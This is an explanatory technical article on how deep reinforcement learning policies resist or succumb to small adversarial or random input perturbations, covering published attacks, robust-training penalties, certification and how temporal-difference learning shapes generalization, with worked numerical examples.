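# Robustness of reinforcement learning policies to input perturbations, and its relation to generalization

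## Background: policies, observations and two kinds of failure

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn it as much reward as possible. In deep RL the agent is a neural network, often one that takes in raw images. A network that plays a video game well during training can still fail afterwards in two ways. It may do badly in situations that never came up in training, which is a failure of generalization. Or it may do badly in a familiar situation because something has slightly altered the image it receives, such as sensor noise, blur or a pattern that an attacker has designed. This is a lack of robustness to input perturbations.

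### States, observations and rewards

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward, which is a single number. In a game, the state is the position and speed of every object and whatever else the program keeps in memory. When the observation reveals the whole state, this loop is a Markov decision process (MDP). Much of the theory assumes this, but in practice observations often leave out part of the state. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) trained a network on the screen images of old console games without giving it access to the emulator's memory. A still image of a ball in flight does not show which way the ball is going, so several states can share one observation.

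The agent's task is to collect a high return, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and the only reward is a 1 at the goal. An agent that reaches it in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has 0.84, so discounting favours the shorter route. An agent takes account of roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 here.

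A policy, written π, is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Most of the policies discussed here give each available action a probability, and the agent either draws its action from those probabilities or takes the most probable one. The value function V(s) is the average return that an agent collects from state s onwards by following the policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent that knew Q for the best possible policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

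### Learning values and learning policies

Value-based agents estimate Q and act on the estimate. The most direct way to learn a value is to wait until the episode ends, add up the discounted rewards that followed a state, and move the estimate towards that total. This is regression on full returns, also known as Monte Carlo learning. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After one step from s to s′ with reward r, it applies the rule

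V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where η is the learning rate. Suppose the estimate for s is 4, the step earns a reward of 1, the estimate for s′ is 5, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and with η = 0.1 the estimate for s rises to 4.15. Had the agent waited and collected a full return of 7, regression would have raised it to 4.3. Full returns are noisy, but they owe nothing to the agent's own guesses. The TD target rests on V(s′), which is itself an unfinished estimate and shifts as learning goes on.

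The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues applies the TD idea to Q. Its network takes images as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over next actions a′ and an earlier copy of the network computes Q(s′, a′). Consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order, so DQN stores the last million frames of experience and trains on batches of 32 randomly chosen steps. To explore, it takes a random action with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

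Policy-gradient agents adjust the policy directly, by changing the network's parameters to make an action more probable. The higher the return that followed the action, the stronger the change. Because returns vary a good deal by luck, most of these agents train a value estimate, called the critic, alongside the policy, called the actor. They then score each action by how much better it turned out than the critic predicted for that state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method that also restrains each round of updates. At the usual setting, once an action's probability has moved about 20 per cent from its value at the start of the round, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. PPO also uses TD learning, to train the critic. In the PPO agents that Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) study in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement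 Learning*, the actor and critic share most of one network, so training the critic also changes layers on which the policy depends.

### Training levels, held-out levels and two sets of games

A game that generates its own levels amounts to a whole family of related MDPs. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the word context for whatever distinguishes one member of the family from another. It may be a random seed or a list of settings, and it stays fixed for the length of an episode. Experimenters train the agent on one set of levels and then test it, with no further learning, on held-out levels: versions of the environment from the same generator on which the agent never trained. The generalization gap is a subtraction:

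gap(π) = average return on training levels − average return on held-out levels.

An agent that averages a return of 8 on its training levels and 5.5 on held-out ones has a gap of 2.5. Kirk and colleagues advise always reporting the held-out return alongside the gap, because a random policy does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero. For the same reason, Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compares both averages with a random floor, the return of a policy that acts uniformly at random on the same levels.

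Two sets of games recur in the experiments. The older is Atari, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console, which researchers run in an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. The console draws 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours. The usual preprocessing, which *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes, shrinks each frame to a grey image of 84 × 84 pixels and lets the agent choose an action only every fourth frame. The network receives a stack of the last four of these images, which show how objects are moving. In the seven games that Mnih and colleagues used, the agent had between 4 and 18 actions to choose from.

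Researchers normally train and test Atari agents on the same game, which has no supply of new levels. Many of the games are also so predictable that an agent could get far by memorizing sequences of moves. To discourage this, experimenters often use sticky actions, where the emulator repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of executing the new one. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2015) started test episodes from positions that professional human players had reached. Such measures vary the states an agent meets but don't create a clean set of held-out levels, so Atari is more useful for testing robustness to altered images than for measuring a generalization gap.

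*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, so that researchers could generate distinct training and test sets for every game. Each game has a generator that turns a seed into a level. All the games provide a 64 × 64 colour image and accept the same 15 actions, though a few actions do nothing in some games. In Maze, the seed determines the layout, which ranges from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells. In Miner, it determines the positions of the boulders, the diamonds and the exit, and in BigFish, it determines when and where each fish appears. The seed also determines the artwork and backgrounds in every game, and some games have a larger pool of these than others.

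Cobbe and colleagues test generalization by training PPO on 500 levels for 200 million steps at the hard setting, and they recommend 200 levels and 25 million steps at the easy setting. Training on 200 levels remains standard. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) does this, as does *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which trains on levels 0 to 199 and tests on an endless stream from level 200 onwards. However, Keshari tests on a fixed set of 100 held-out levels, and Lyle and colleagues train their agents on only 10 levels. An agent trained on 10 levels faces a much harder test than one trained on 500, so a generalization gap is hard to interpret without knowing the split.

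### One frame, three changes

CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, is a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of the level and must get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. For example, a frame from a training level might show the character running towards the edge of a chasm, and a trained policy jumps at this point.

Suppose something alters the image before it reaches the agent, shifting each of the frame's 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers by about one per cent of its range. The chasm is still in the same place, and jumping is still right. This kind of change is called an observation perturbation. It alters what the agent sees but leaves the true state of the environment as it was. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, write the alteration as a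 function ν. The agent picks its action from π(a|ν(s)), but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state s. If the altered image leads the network to keep running, the character falls into the chasm.

The size of a perturbation must be limited, because an unlimited one could replace the frame with anything. Within the limit, the perturbation may be a natural image change, such as a blur, a small rotation or a change in brightness, chosen without reference to the policy. It may also be the worst-case (or adversarial) perturbation, the one that harms the agent's performance most. Perturbation robustness is how little a policy's actions or return change under perturbations of a stated kind and size.

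In the next example, the game itself draws the same scene with different artwork, and nothing alters the image afterward. The background is blue instead of brown and the ground has a new texture, but the character and the chasm are in the same places, so jumping is still the right action. Unlike in the previous example, most of the pixels differ, many of them by a lot, and the new look lasts for the whole level. Background colour and ground texture are irrelevant features, which are parts of the observation that do not affect which action is best.

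Whether new artwork creates a new state depends partly on how the state is defined. Kirk and colleagues include the context in the state, and in this case the context affects only the function that turns the underlying situation into an image. Their survey therefore treats altered object colours and camera angles as tests of generalization. But a researcher who recoloured the same frame after the game had drawn it could just as well call the change a perturbation, so appearance changes can belong to either research literature.

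Finally, the character may be in a new level. It again runs towards a chasm, but a saw now stands where it would land. The true state is different, and the jump that was right before is now fatal, so the character has to stop or take off from somewhere else. The policy must produce a good action for a situation that did not occur in training.

A good policy acts the same after a perturbation or a change of artwork. On a new level it may have to act differently, and a network insensitive to the change would lose the game. Insensitivity to the input therefore does not guarantee generalization. For example, a policy that jumps on every frame is perfectly robust to perturbations but useless. Experiments are needed to determine whether a method that improves one also improves the other. Procgen complicates these experiments because one seed controls both artwork and layout, so a drop in return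 on held-out levels does not by itself show which of the two caused it.

In RL, "robust" can also describe a policy that still works when the environment's physics change, for example because a robot arm is heavier. The agent then sees the true state, but the rules of motion have changed. Zhang and colleagues keep this meaning separate from robustness to input perturbations.

### Comparing policies, and copying one into another

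Measuring how far a perturbation has moved a policy takes some distance between two sets of action probabilities. Suppose the policy at the chasm has only two actions. On the clean frame it jumps with probability 0.9 and runs with probability 0.1; on the perturbed frame the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here that is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no action. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities as ratios:

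KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.31, so the order matters. KL divergence is also sensitive to changes in small probabilities. If the probability of one of two actions falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is about 0.01, the same as for a fall from 0.50 to 0.49, but the KL divergence is more than 180 times larger. The two measures satisfy the inequality TV ≤ √(KL/2), which Zhang and colleagues use because total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions.

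A cruder measure is action agreement, the share of states in which the policy picks the same action with and without the perturbation. If the agent always takes its most probable action, it jumps in both versions of the example, so action agreement shows no change.

KL divergence doubles as a training loss. In policy distillation a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the action choices of an existing policy, the teacher. The teacher plays the game while the experimenter stores each observation oᵢ along with the teacher's output. The student then trains on this store by ordinary supervised learning, without rewards or TD targets, to minimize

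L = Σᵢ KL(πₜ(·|oᵢ) ‖ πₛ(·|oᵢ)),

where πₜ is the teacher's policy and πₛ the student's. Lyle and colleagues use a variant with the student's distribution in first place and an added term for the student's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities.

A DQN teacher outputs action values rather than probabilities. Rusu and colleagues convert the values to probabilities by dividing them by a temperature τ and applying the softmax function, which exponentiates each result and rescales them all to sum to 1. For two actions with values 2.00 and 2.01, the probabilities at τ = 1 are 0.4975 and 0.5025, so the student learns almost nothing about which action the teacher would take. At τ = 0.01, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73.

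In post-training distillation, the teacher has finished learning and the student starts from fresh random parameters. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) treats behaviour cloning as a special case of distillation in which the student has only a record of the states the teacher visited and the actions it took there.

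## How a small change in the observation becomes lost reward

In 2017 two research groups showed that attacks designed for image classifiers also work on game-playing agents. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents trained to play four Atari games with DQN or one of two policy-gradient methods, TRPO and A3C. Changing each input value by 0.001, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), often cut the score by half or more. DQN agents were the most susceptible. In Pong, a DQN agent that moved its paddle correctly on the clean image missed the ball on the altered one.

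A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so rounding would erase it. To use a perturbation that small, an attacker must alter the network's input after the software has converted the image. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's own network. Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on a different policy trained for the same game and applied them to the target's input. These lowered the score less than perturbations computed on the target itself, but the drop was still significant in most games.

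*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on an A3C agent playing Pong. Noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.02 had little effect on the agent, while noise between 0 and 0.05 severely reduced its score. The adversarial perturbations succeeded at much smaller sizes, and Kos and Song used 0.001 for most of their other attacks.

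### The size limit and two standard attacks

Most of this work limits how far each input value may move. The permitted observations form a set around the true one, called an epsilon-ball:

B(s) = {ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}.

Huang and colleagues also tried a cap on the total change, summed over all input values. Their agents received 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, so ε = 0.001 allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In Pong, the attack used this allowance to draw a false ball below the real one. For a given ε, this kind of attack lowered scores the most, but a person could see the changes.

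The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛJ(s)).

J is a loss that grows as the network moves away from its original answer, and the gradient ∇ₛJ shows how J changes with each input value. FGSM moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises J. For a policy, Huang and colleagues treat the agent's preferred action as the right answer and use the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the probability of that action falls. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change in the input usually leaves the action unchanged and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore apply a softmax to the Q-values when computing the attack, but the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

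Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

sᵏ⁺¹ = Π[sᵏ + α · sign(∇ₛJ(sᵏ))].

If a value has moved more than ε from the original, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, more damaging perturbations could exist. Surviving PGD is therefore good evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

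### When an action flips

A network gives each action a score, which is a Q-value in DQN and the input to the softmax in a policy network. Let the margin m be the score of the best action minus the score of the runner-up. The agent's preferred action changes when a perturbation δ pushes the margin below zero. For small perturbations,

m(s + δ) ≈ m(s) + g · δ,

where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. The worst δ within the limit moves every value by ε against the sign of its gradient entry. All the small effects then add up, and the margin falls by ε Σ|gᵢ|. The action flips at about

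ε* = m / Σ|gᵢ|.

Random noise is uncoordinated, so some of its effects raise the margin, others lower it, and most of them cancel. If each value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the change in the margin has a standard deviation of only σ√(Σgᵢ²).

Suppose an Atari agent has 28,224 input values, a margin of 1, and gradient entries that all have size 0.01. The sizes add up to 282.24, so a worst-case change of 1/282.24, or about 0.0035 per pixel, flips the action. That is slightly less than one grey level. Noise with standard deviation σ typically moves the margin by 0.01 × √28,224 × σ = 1.68σ, so σ must reach about 0.6 to move it by 1. Noise that strong would ruin the picture but would flip the action in only about one frame in six, because half of the time it increases the margin.

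The ratio between the two sizes is √28,224 = 168. If someone tested this agent with noise of standard deviation 0.0035, the action would change only at a deviation of 168 standard deviations, which would never happen. The tester could run millions of frames and record perfect action agreement without discovering the perturbation of the same size that flips the action every time.

The factor of 168 is the maximum in this simple model for an input of this size, reached only when all gradient entries have equal magnitude. If only 100 values affected the margin, all equally, the factor would be 10. The maximum is also lower for smaller inputs, and is 42 for the 42 × 42 values that Kos and Song's agent received. Their noise was also never negative, so it brightened the whole image as well as making it grainy, and a uniform shift does not cancel out the way independent noise does.

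The straight-line approximation also has limits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined image classifiers along the line from a clean image to its FGSM version and found them significantly less linear in that direction than in random ones, contrary to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. The true threshold could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate of 0.0035. PGD is less affected by this curvature because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

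Tests with random noise can miss a policy's vulnerability to attack, even when its observations are much smaller than images. Zhang and colleagues tested PPO agents on simulated walking robots, whose observations are lists of measurements. In Walker2d, which has 17 measurements, an ordinary agent scored 4,620 without perturbation, 4,480 with random noise, and 914 under the strongest of five attacks, with the same ε for noise and attacks. In Humanoid, which has 376, the scores were 5,271, 5,648 and 884, so a test with noise alone would have shown no problem.

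### From a wrong action to a bad episode

A changed action doesn't always reduce reward. Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects, so some changes make no difference to the game. Others happen when the agent has time to recover. When Kos and Song perturbed every tenth frame, the attack was not very effective. They then attacked only when the agent's value estimate was high, meaning it was close to scoring. This attack perturbed about as many frames, 120 per episode instead of 125, but was much more effective.

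Zhang and colleagues describe the whole process as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It is an ordinary MDP in which the alteration ν is the work of an adversary, which may replace the true state s by any observation in B(s) while the game itself continues from s. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst possible adversary satisfies

V_wc(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV_wc(s′)],

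where p(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. The adversary chooses what the agent sees, and therefore how it acts, but has no other power over the game. The minimum takes later states into account, so the worst perturbation now may be one that costs nothing immediately and leads somewhere bad.

A small example from the same paper has three states and two actions. In each state, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the best policy has a value of 100. The right action in the first state is the wrong one in the other two, so an adversary that can swap the states' appearances reduces that value to 0. A policy that ignores its observation and chooses either action with equal probability has a value of 50 with or without the adversary. This adversary can make any state look like any other, which is far more than a small perturbation allows, but the example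 shows that the best policy for clean observations can be the worst choice under attack. Zhang and colleagues also prove that when policies may use only the current observation, some SA-MDPs have no single policy that is best in every state.

An attack that only pushes the agent away from its preferred action can fail to cause the worst outcome. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in a grid world. The routes to the reward and the penalty both pass through one cell, where the agent must step right. An attacker who discourages that step at every visit keeps the agent from the reward but also from the penalty. To do the most harm, the attacker has to let the agent take that step and mislead it later.

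*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to find such long-term attacks. Once the victim's policy is fixed, it is part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary can train like any other agent, with the negative of the victim's reward as its own reward. The adversary doesn't need access to the victim's gradients. On two simulated robots, an earlier attack had made the victim stop moving, which left it with a small positive return. The learned adversary made it walk backwards, which gave it a strongly negative return.

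The 2021 paper also distinguishes a fragile network from a fragile policy. In its grid world, the agent looks up its actions in a table instead of using a network. The adversary can repeatedly drive the agent into a trap by shifting its apparent position by one cell. Smoothing a network's outputs would not help, because the right action differs between neighbouring cells. An agent that remembers its earlier observations can do better, because it can detect when its apparent position is inconsistent with its moves. In Atari, by contrast, a tiny pixel change leaves the ball clearly visible, and the paper identifies the network as the more likely source of weakness.

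### A bound on the lost return

If perturbations barely change the action probabilities, they cannot cost much return. Zhang and colleagues put a number on this in 2020, and Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected it. Let J(π) be the policy's average return and J(π^wc) its average return under the worst-case adversary. Then

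J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ [2 max|R| / (1 − γ)²] · E[TV(π, π^wc)],

where max|R| is the largest reward in absolute value and TV is the total variation distance between the action probabilities with and without the perturbation. The average E runs over the states that the agent visits when nobody perturbs it.

The constant combines two sources of lost reward. A different action can earn a different reward immediately, which over an episode contributes at most 2 max|R|/(1 − γ) times the average distance. It can also take the agent to states it would not otherwise have visited, which adds at most 2γ max|R|/(1 − γ)² times the distance. The original version left out the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the first term. With rewards between −1 and 1, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99, which hardly matters in practice, and from 6 to 8 at γ = 0.5. The new version also uses the average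 distance over visited states instead of the largest distance in any state.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, an average distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 20,000 × 0.01 = 200. This bound is useless because the return always lies between −100 and 100, so no policy could lose more than 200 anyway. An average distance of 0.001 gives an informative bound of 20. The bound is informative only when the average distance is below 1 − γ. The agent's horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so above that threshold it can expect at least one changed action within its horizon, and the bound has to cover the case where a single wrong action ruins everything after it.

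For a DQN agent, the distance in each state is 1 if the action changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the share of visited states where the action changes. At γ = 0.99, this bound gives no useful guarantee even for an agent that keeps its action in 99 per cent of states. The agent may still lose very little reward, because a large distance does not always lead to a large loss, as the duplicate actions in Pong show.

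### Turning the bound into a training penalty

The bound suggests training the agent to keep its action probabilities steady. The usual form is

total loss = ordinary RL loss + λ · robustness penalty,

where the weight λ sets how much robustness counts against return on clean observations. SA-Reg, the penalty that Zhang and colleagues derived from their bound, is the largest change in the policy that any observation in the epsilon-ball can produce, averaged over states. They measure it with KL divergence for PPO. For DQN, they penalize the smallest margin between the agent's preferred action and any other action within the ball, until that margin exceeds a small constant. This applies pressure exactly where an action is close to flipping.

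Finding the largest change is hard. KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean observation, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or use convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's outputs over the whole ball. These limits may be loose, but the true worst case cannot exceed them, so reducing them restricts how bad it can be.

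In Atari tests with ε = 1/255, PGD lowered an ordinary DQN agent's score in Pong from 21 to −21, the worst possible result. An agent trained with the penalty and convex relaxation scored 21 with and without the attack. In Freeway, the ordinary agent fell from 34 to 0, while the penalized agent stayed at 30, which is 4 points below the ordinary agent's score on clean images. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent dropped from 1,308 to 56 and the penalized one only from 1,235 to 1,232. Simply training on attacked frames worked much worse. In Pong, an agent trained with half of its frames under attack still scored −21 when attacked, and only about 10 on clean images.

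Two later penalties, Radial and WocaR-RL, depend on how harmful a changed action would be. Andam and colleagues express both through the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Radial uses the limits from convex relaxation to build a pessimistic policy, in which better-than-average actions get their lowest possible probability and worse-than-average ones their highest. It then trains the agent to do well even under that policy. WocaR-RL estimates each action's value assuming the adversary keeps attacking afterwards, and favours actions that remain good in that case.

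Researchers had noticed that both methods became more robust when combined with SA-Reg. Andam and colleagues explain this with new bounds. For Radial,

J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ −[1/(1 − γ)] · E[A(s, a)] + [2γ max|A| / (1 − γ)²] · E[TV(π, π^wc)],

with a drawn from the perturbed policy. The first term is Radial's own penalty. It measures the cost of wrong actions in the states that the agent normally visits. The second is SA-Reg's penalty, and it covers the drift into other states, which Radial's term leaves out. The combination makes sense because each penalty accounts for a different part of the loss.

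The corresponding bound for WocaR-RL is less persuasive. It too consists of the method's own term plus a multiple of SA-Reg's. But by a standard identity, included in the paper's appendix, WocaR-RL's term equals −[J(π) − J(π^wc)], the lost return with its sign reversed. Moving this term to the left-hand side gives the SA-Reg bound with both sides doubled. The inequality is correct, but it only gives a reason to add SA-Reg, not to use WocaR-RL.

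Andam and colleagues also propose RaC, a group of methods that replace a hand-chosen λ with one that rises whenever the agent violates a condition on robustness. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial require the estimated loss under attack to stay within a chosen share of the agent's return. RaC-Mono requires that worst-case performance never decline from one update to the next.

They tested eight methods on three simulated robots, training each agent for two million steps. For every method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers against that agent. The attackers came from three families, including the learned adversary from 2021. The attacks alone took about 33,000 hours of processor time. Each cell below gives the agent's return without perturbation, followed by its lowest return under the three families.

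| Training method | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial + SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
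| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

Adding SA-Reg improved the attacked return of both Radial and WocaR-RL on every robot. WocaR-RL alone did very badly, which fits the algebra above. SA-Reg alone was also unreliable, and its Walker2d agent lost more than 90 per cent of its return. A RaC method had the best worst-case result on each robot, but which method was best varied between robots, and RaC-Radial did worse than plain Radial on HalfCheetah.

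The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain. Each cell describes one agent, which Andam and colleagues picked from a larger set because it did best under attack, so a single training run would probably produce a worse one. Returns also varied widely between episodes. Under one family of attacks, RaC-Radial's return of 4,849 on Walker2d had a standard deviation of 2,002.

The condition in RaC also doesn't guarantee that the loss stays within the chosen tolerance. The Hopper agent trained with RaC-Radial lost 43 per cent of its reward, although its tolerance was 20 per cent. The true loss can exceed the limit because, to make training practical, the method drops one term of the bound and estimates the largest advantage from recent experience.

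Certification methods provide guarantees for a policy that has already been trained. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several. One, CROP, averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation. The averaged values cannot change abruptly, so the margin between the best two actions gives a perturbation size below which the chosen action cannot change. Unlike the estimate m/Σ|gᵢ|, this guarantee does not assume that the network is linear, but it applies to the agent that acts on the averaged values, not to the original agent.

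Li and colleagues certify a minimum for a measure of return that also penalizes variability. They found that training an agent to avoid risk generally raised this certified minimum, especially for larger perturbations. Past a certain point, more risk aversion lowered it again, because the agent became too cautious to earn much reward even without an attack.

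## How temporal-difference learning leads networks to memorize states

An agent memorizes its training states when it learns a separate prediction for each one instead of a rule that covers them all. It can then perform well in training but have learned nothing useful for states it hasn't seen. Lyle and colleagues argue that TD learning pushes networks towards memorization because it learns the value function's sharp differences between successive states early and its overall level late. They support this with a proof about value tables, a less rigorous extension to neural networks, and measurements on trained agents.

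### Fast and slow parts of a value function

Suppose that the policy stays fixed and the agent keeps a table with one value estimate per state. The transition matrix P lists the probability P(x, x′) that the agent moves from state x to state x′ in one step. Lyle and colleagues measure how uneven a function V is by its expected variation:

ρ(V) = Σₓ |V(x) − Σₓ′ P(x, x′) V(x′)|

This sum compares each state's value with the average value one step later. V is smooth if the sum is small, and a constant function has a variation of zero.

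An eigenvector of P is a pattern of values v for which averaging over next states multiplies every value by the same number λ, the eigenvalue, so Pv = λv. The variation of such a pattern is |1 − λ| Σₓ|v(x)|. A pattern with λ close to 1 changes little from one step to the next, while at λ = −1 the expected value switches sign at every step. If P has a full set of real eigenvectors, any value function is a weighted sum of them, and we can follow each component separately.

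With very small learning steps, training approximates a continuous process. Under regression on full returns, the error in every component shrinks at the same rate, as e^(−t). Under TD learning, the error in the component with eigenvalue λ is

error(t) = e^(−(1 − γλ)t) · error(0).

For γ = 0.99, the rate 1 − γλ is 0.01 at λ = 1, 0.505 at λ = 0.5, 1 at λ = 0 and 1.99 at λ = −1. TD learning is therefore slower than regression for components with positive eigenvalues and faster for those with negative ones. The smoothest component is learned slowly because the errors in the estimates and their targets nearly cancel. If every estimate is too low by 1, every target is too low by 0.99, which leaves a TD error of only 0.01.

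The same factor appears in the TD error, the quantity that the agent tries to reduce:

squared TD error = Σᵢ (1 − γλᵢ)² · (error in component i)².

This is exact when the eigenvectors are orthogonal, as they are for a symmetric P. Lyle and colleagues state it as an upper bound in other cases, but the bound can fail when two eigenvectors point in similar directions.

### A chain with two states

In a simple example, an agent moves between states A and B. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.25 and switches with probability 0.75. One eigenvector of the transition matrix is (1, 1), the common level of the two states, with eigenvalue 1. The other is (1, −1), the difference between them, with eigenvalue −0.5. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards of 3.09 in A and −2.89 in B, the true values are 12 and 8. The common level is then 10, with A 2 above it and B 2 below.

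Both estimates start at 0. The table compares the two learning methods at time 2.

| | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Squared value error | Squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 208 | 17.9 |
| TD learning, time 2 | 2.1 | −1.7 | 192 | 0.06 |
| Regression on full returns, time 2 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 0.33 |
| True values | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

TD learning now estimates the difference as 3.8, close to the true value of 4, but it estimates the average as 0.2 instead of 10. The squared TD error has still fallen by more than 99 per cent, so learning looks almost complete by that measure. This is because the error in the average made up only 0.1 per cent of the squared TD error at the start, although it made up 96 per cent of the squared value error. TD learning takes about 300 units of time to bring the average within 5 per cent of its true value, but only 2 for the difference.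 Regression takes 3 for both.

A constant offset is easy to represent, so learning it late would not by itself hurt generalization. Larger environments also have components with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, such as a gradual rise in value as the agent approaches a goal. These components describe how distant states relate to one another, and TD learning also learns them slowly. Lyle and colleagues ran tabular TD learning on MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and found that the 25 smoothest components converged more slowly than 25 components with negative eigenvalues.

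Many games do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. If an agent crosses a level once and never returns to an earlier state, P generally lacks a full set of eigenvectors. The broader idea still applies, because TD learning needs repeated updates to pass information about a distant reward back to the start. *StructRL* (2026) describes this pattern in distributional RL, where agents learn the distribution of possible returns instead of the average. Learning tended to be most active early in training for states close to the goal, and later for more distant states.

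### Why generalization makes TD learning unstable

When value estimates are stored in a table, each learning step changes only one of them. In a network, states share parameters, so a learning step on one state also changes the predictions for others. This effect, called interference, is necessary for training to improve predictions for states outside the training set, but it can also make TD learning unstable.

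For example, suppose that state A always leads to state B, there are no rewards, and the agent trains only on A. Both true values are 0, but the estimates start at 1 for A and 2 for B. With γ = 0.99, the TD target for A is 1.98. With a table, A's estimate converges to 1.98, which is wrong but stable. Suppose instead that the agent uses a network in which any change to A's estimate changes B's by twice as much. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises A's estimate to 1.098 and B's to 2.196. This raises the target to 2.17, and the estimates grow without limit.

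With regression on full returns, the same interference would help. The target for A would be 0, and as A's estimate fell from 1 to 0, B's would fall from 2 to 0. The network would learn the correct value of B without ever training on it.

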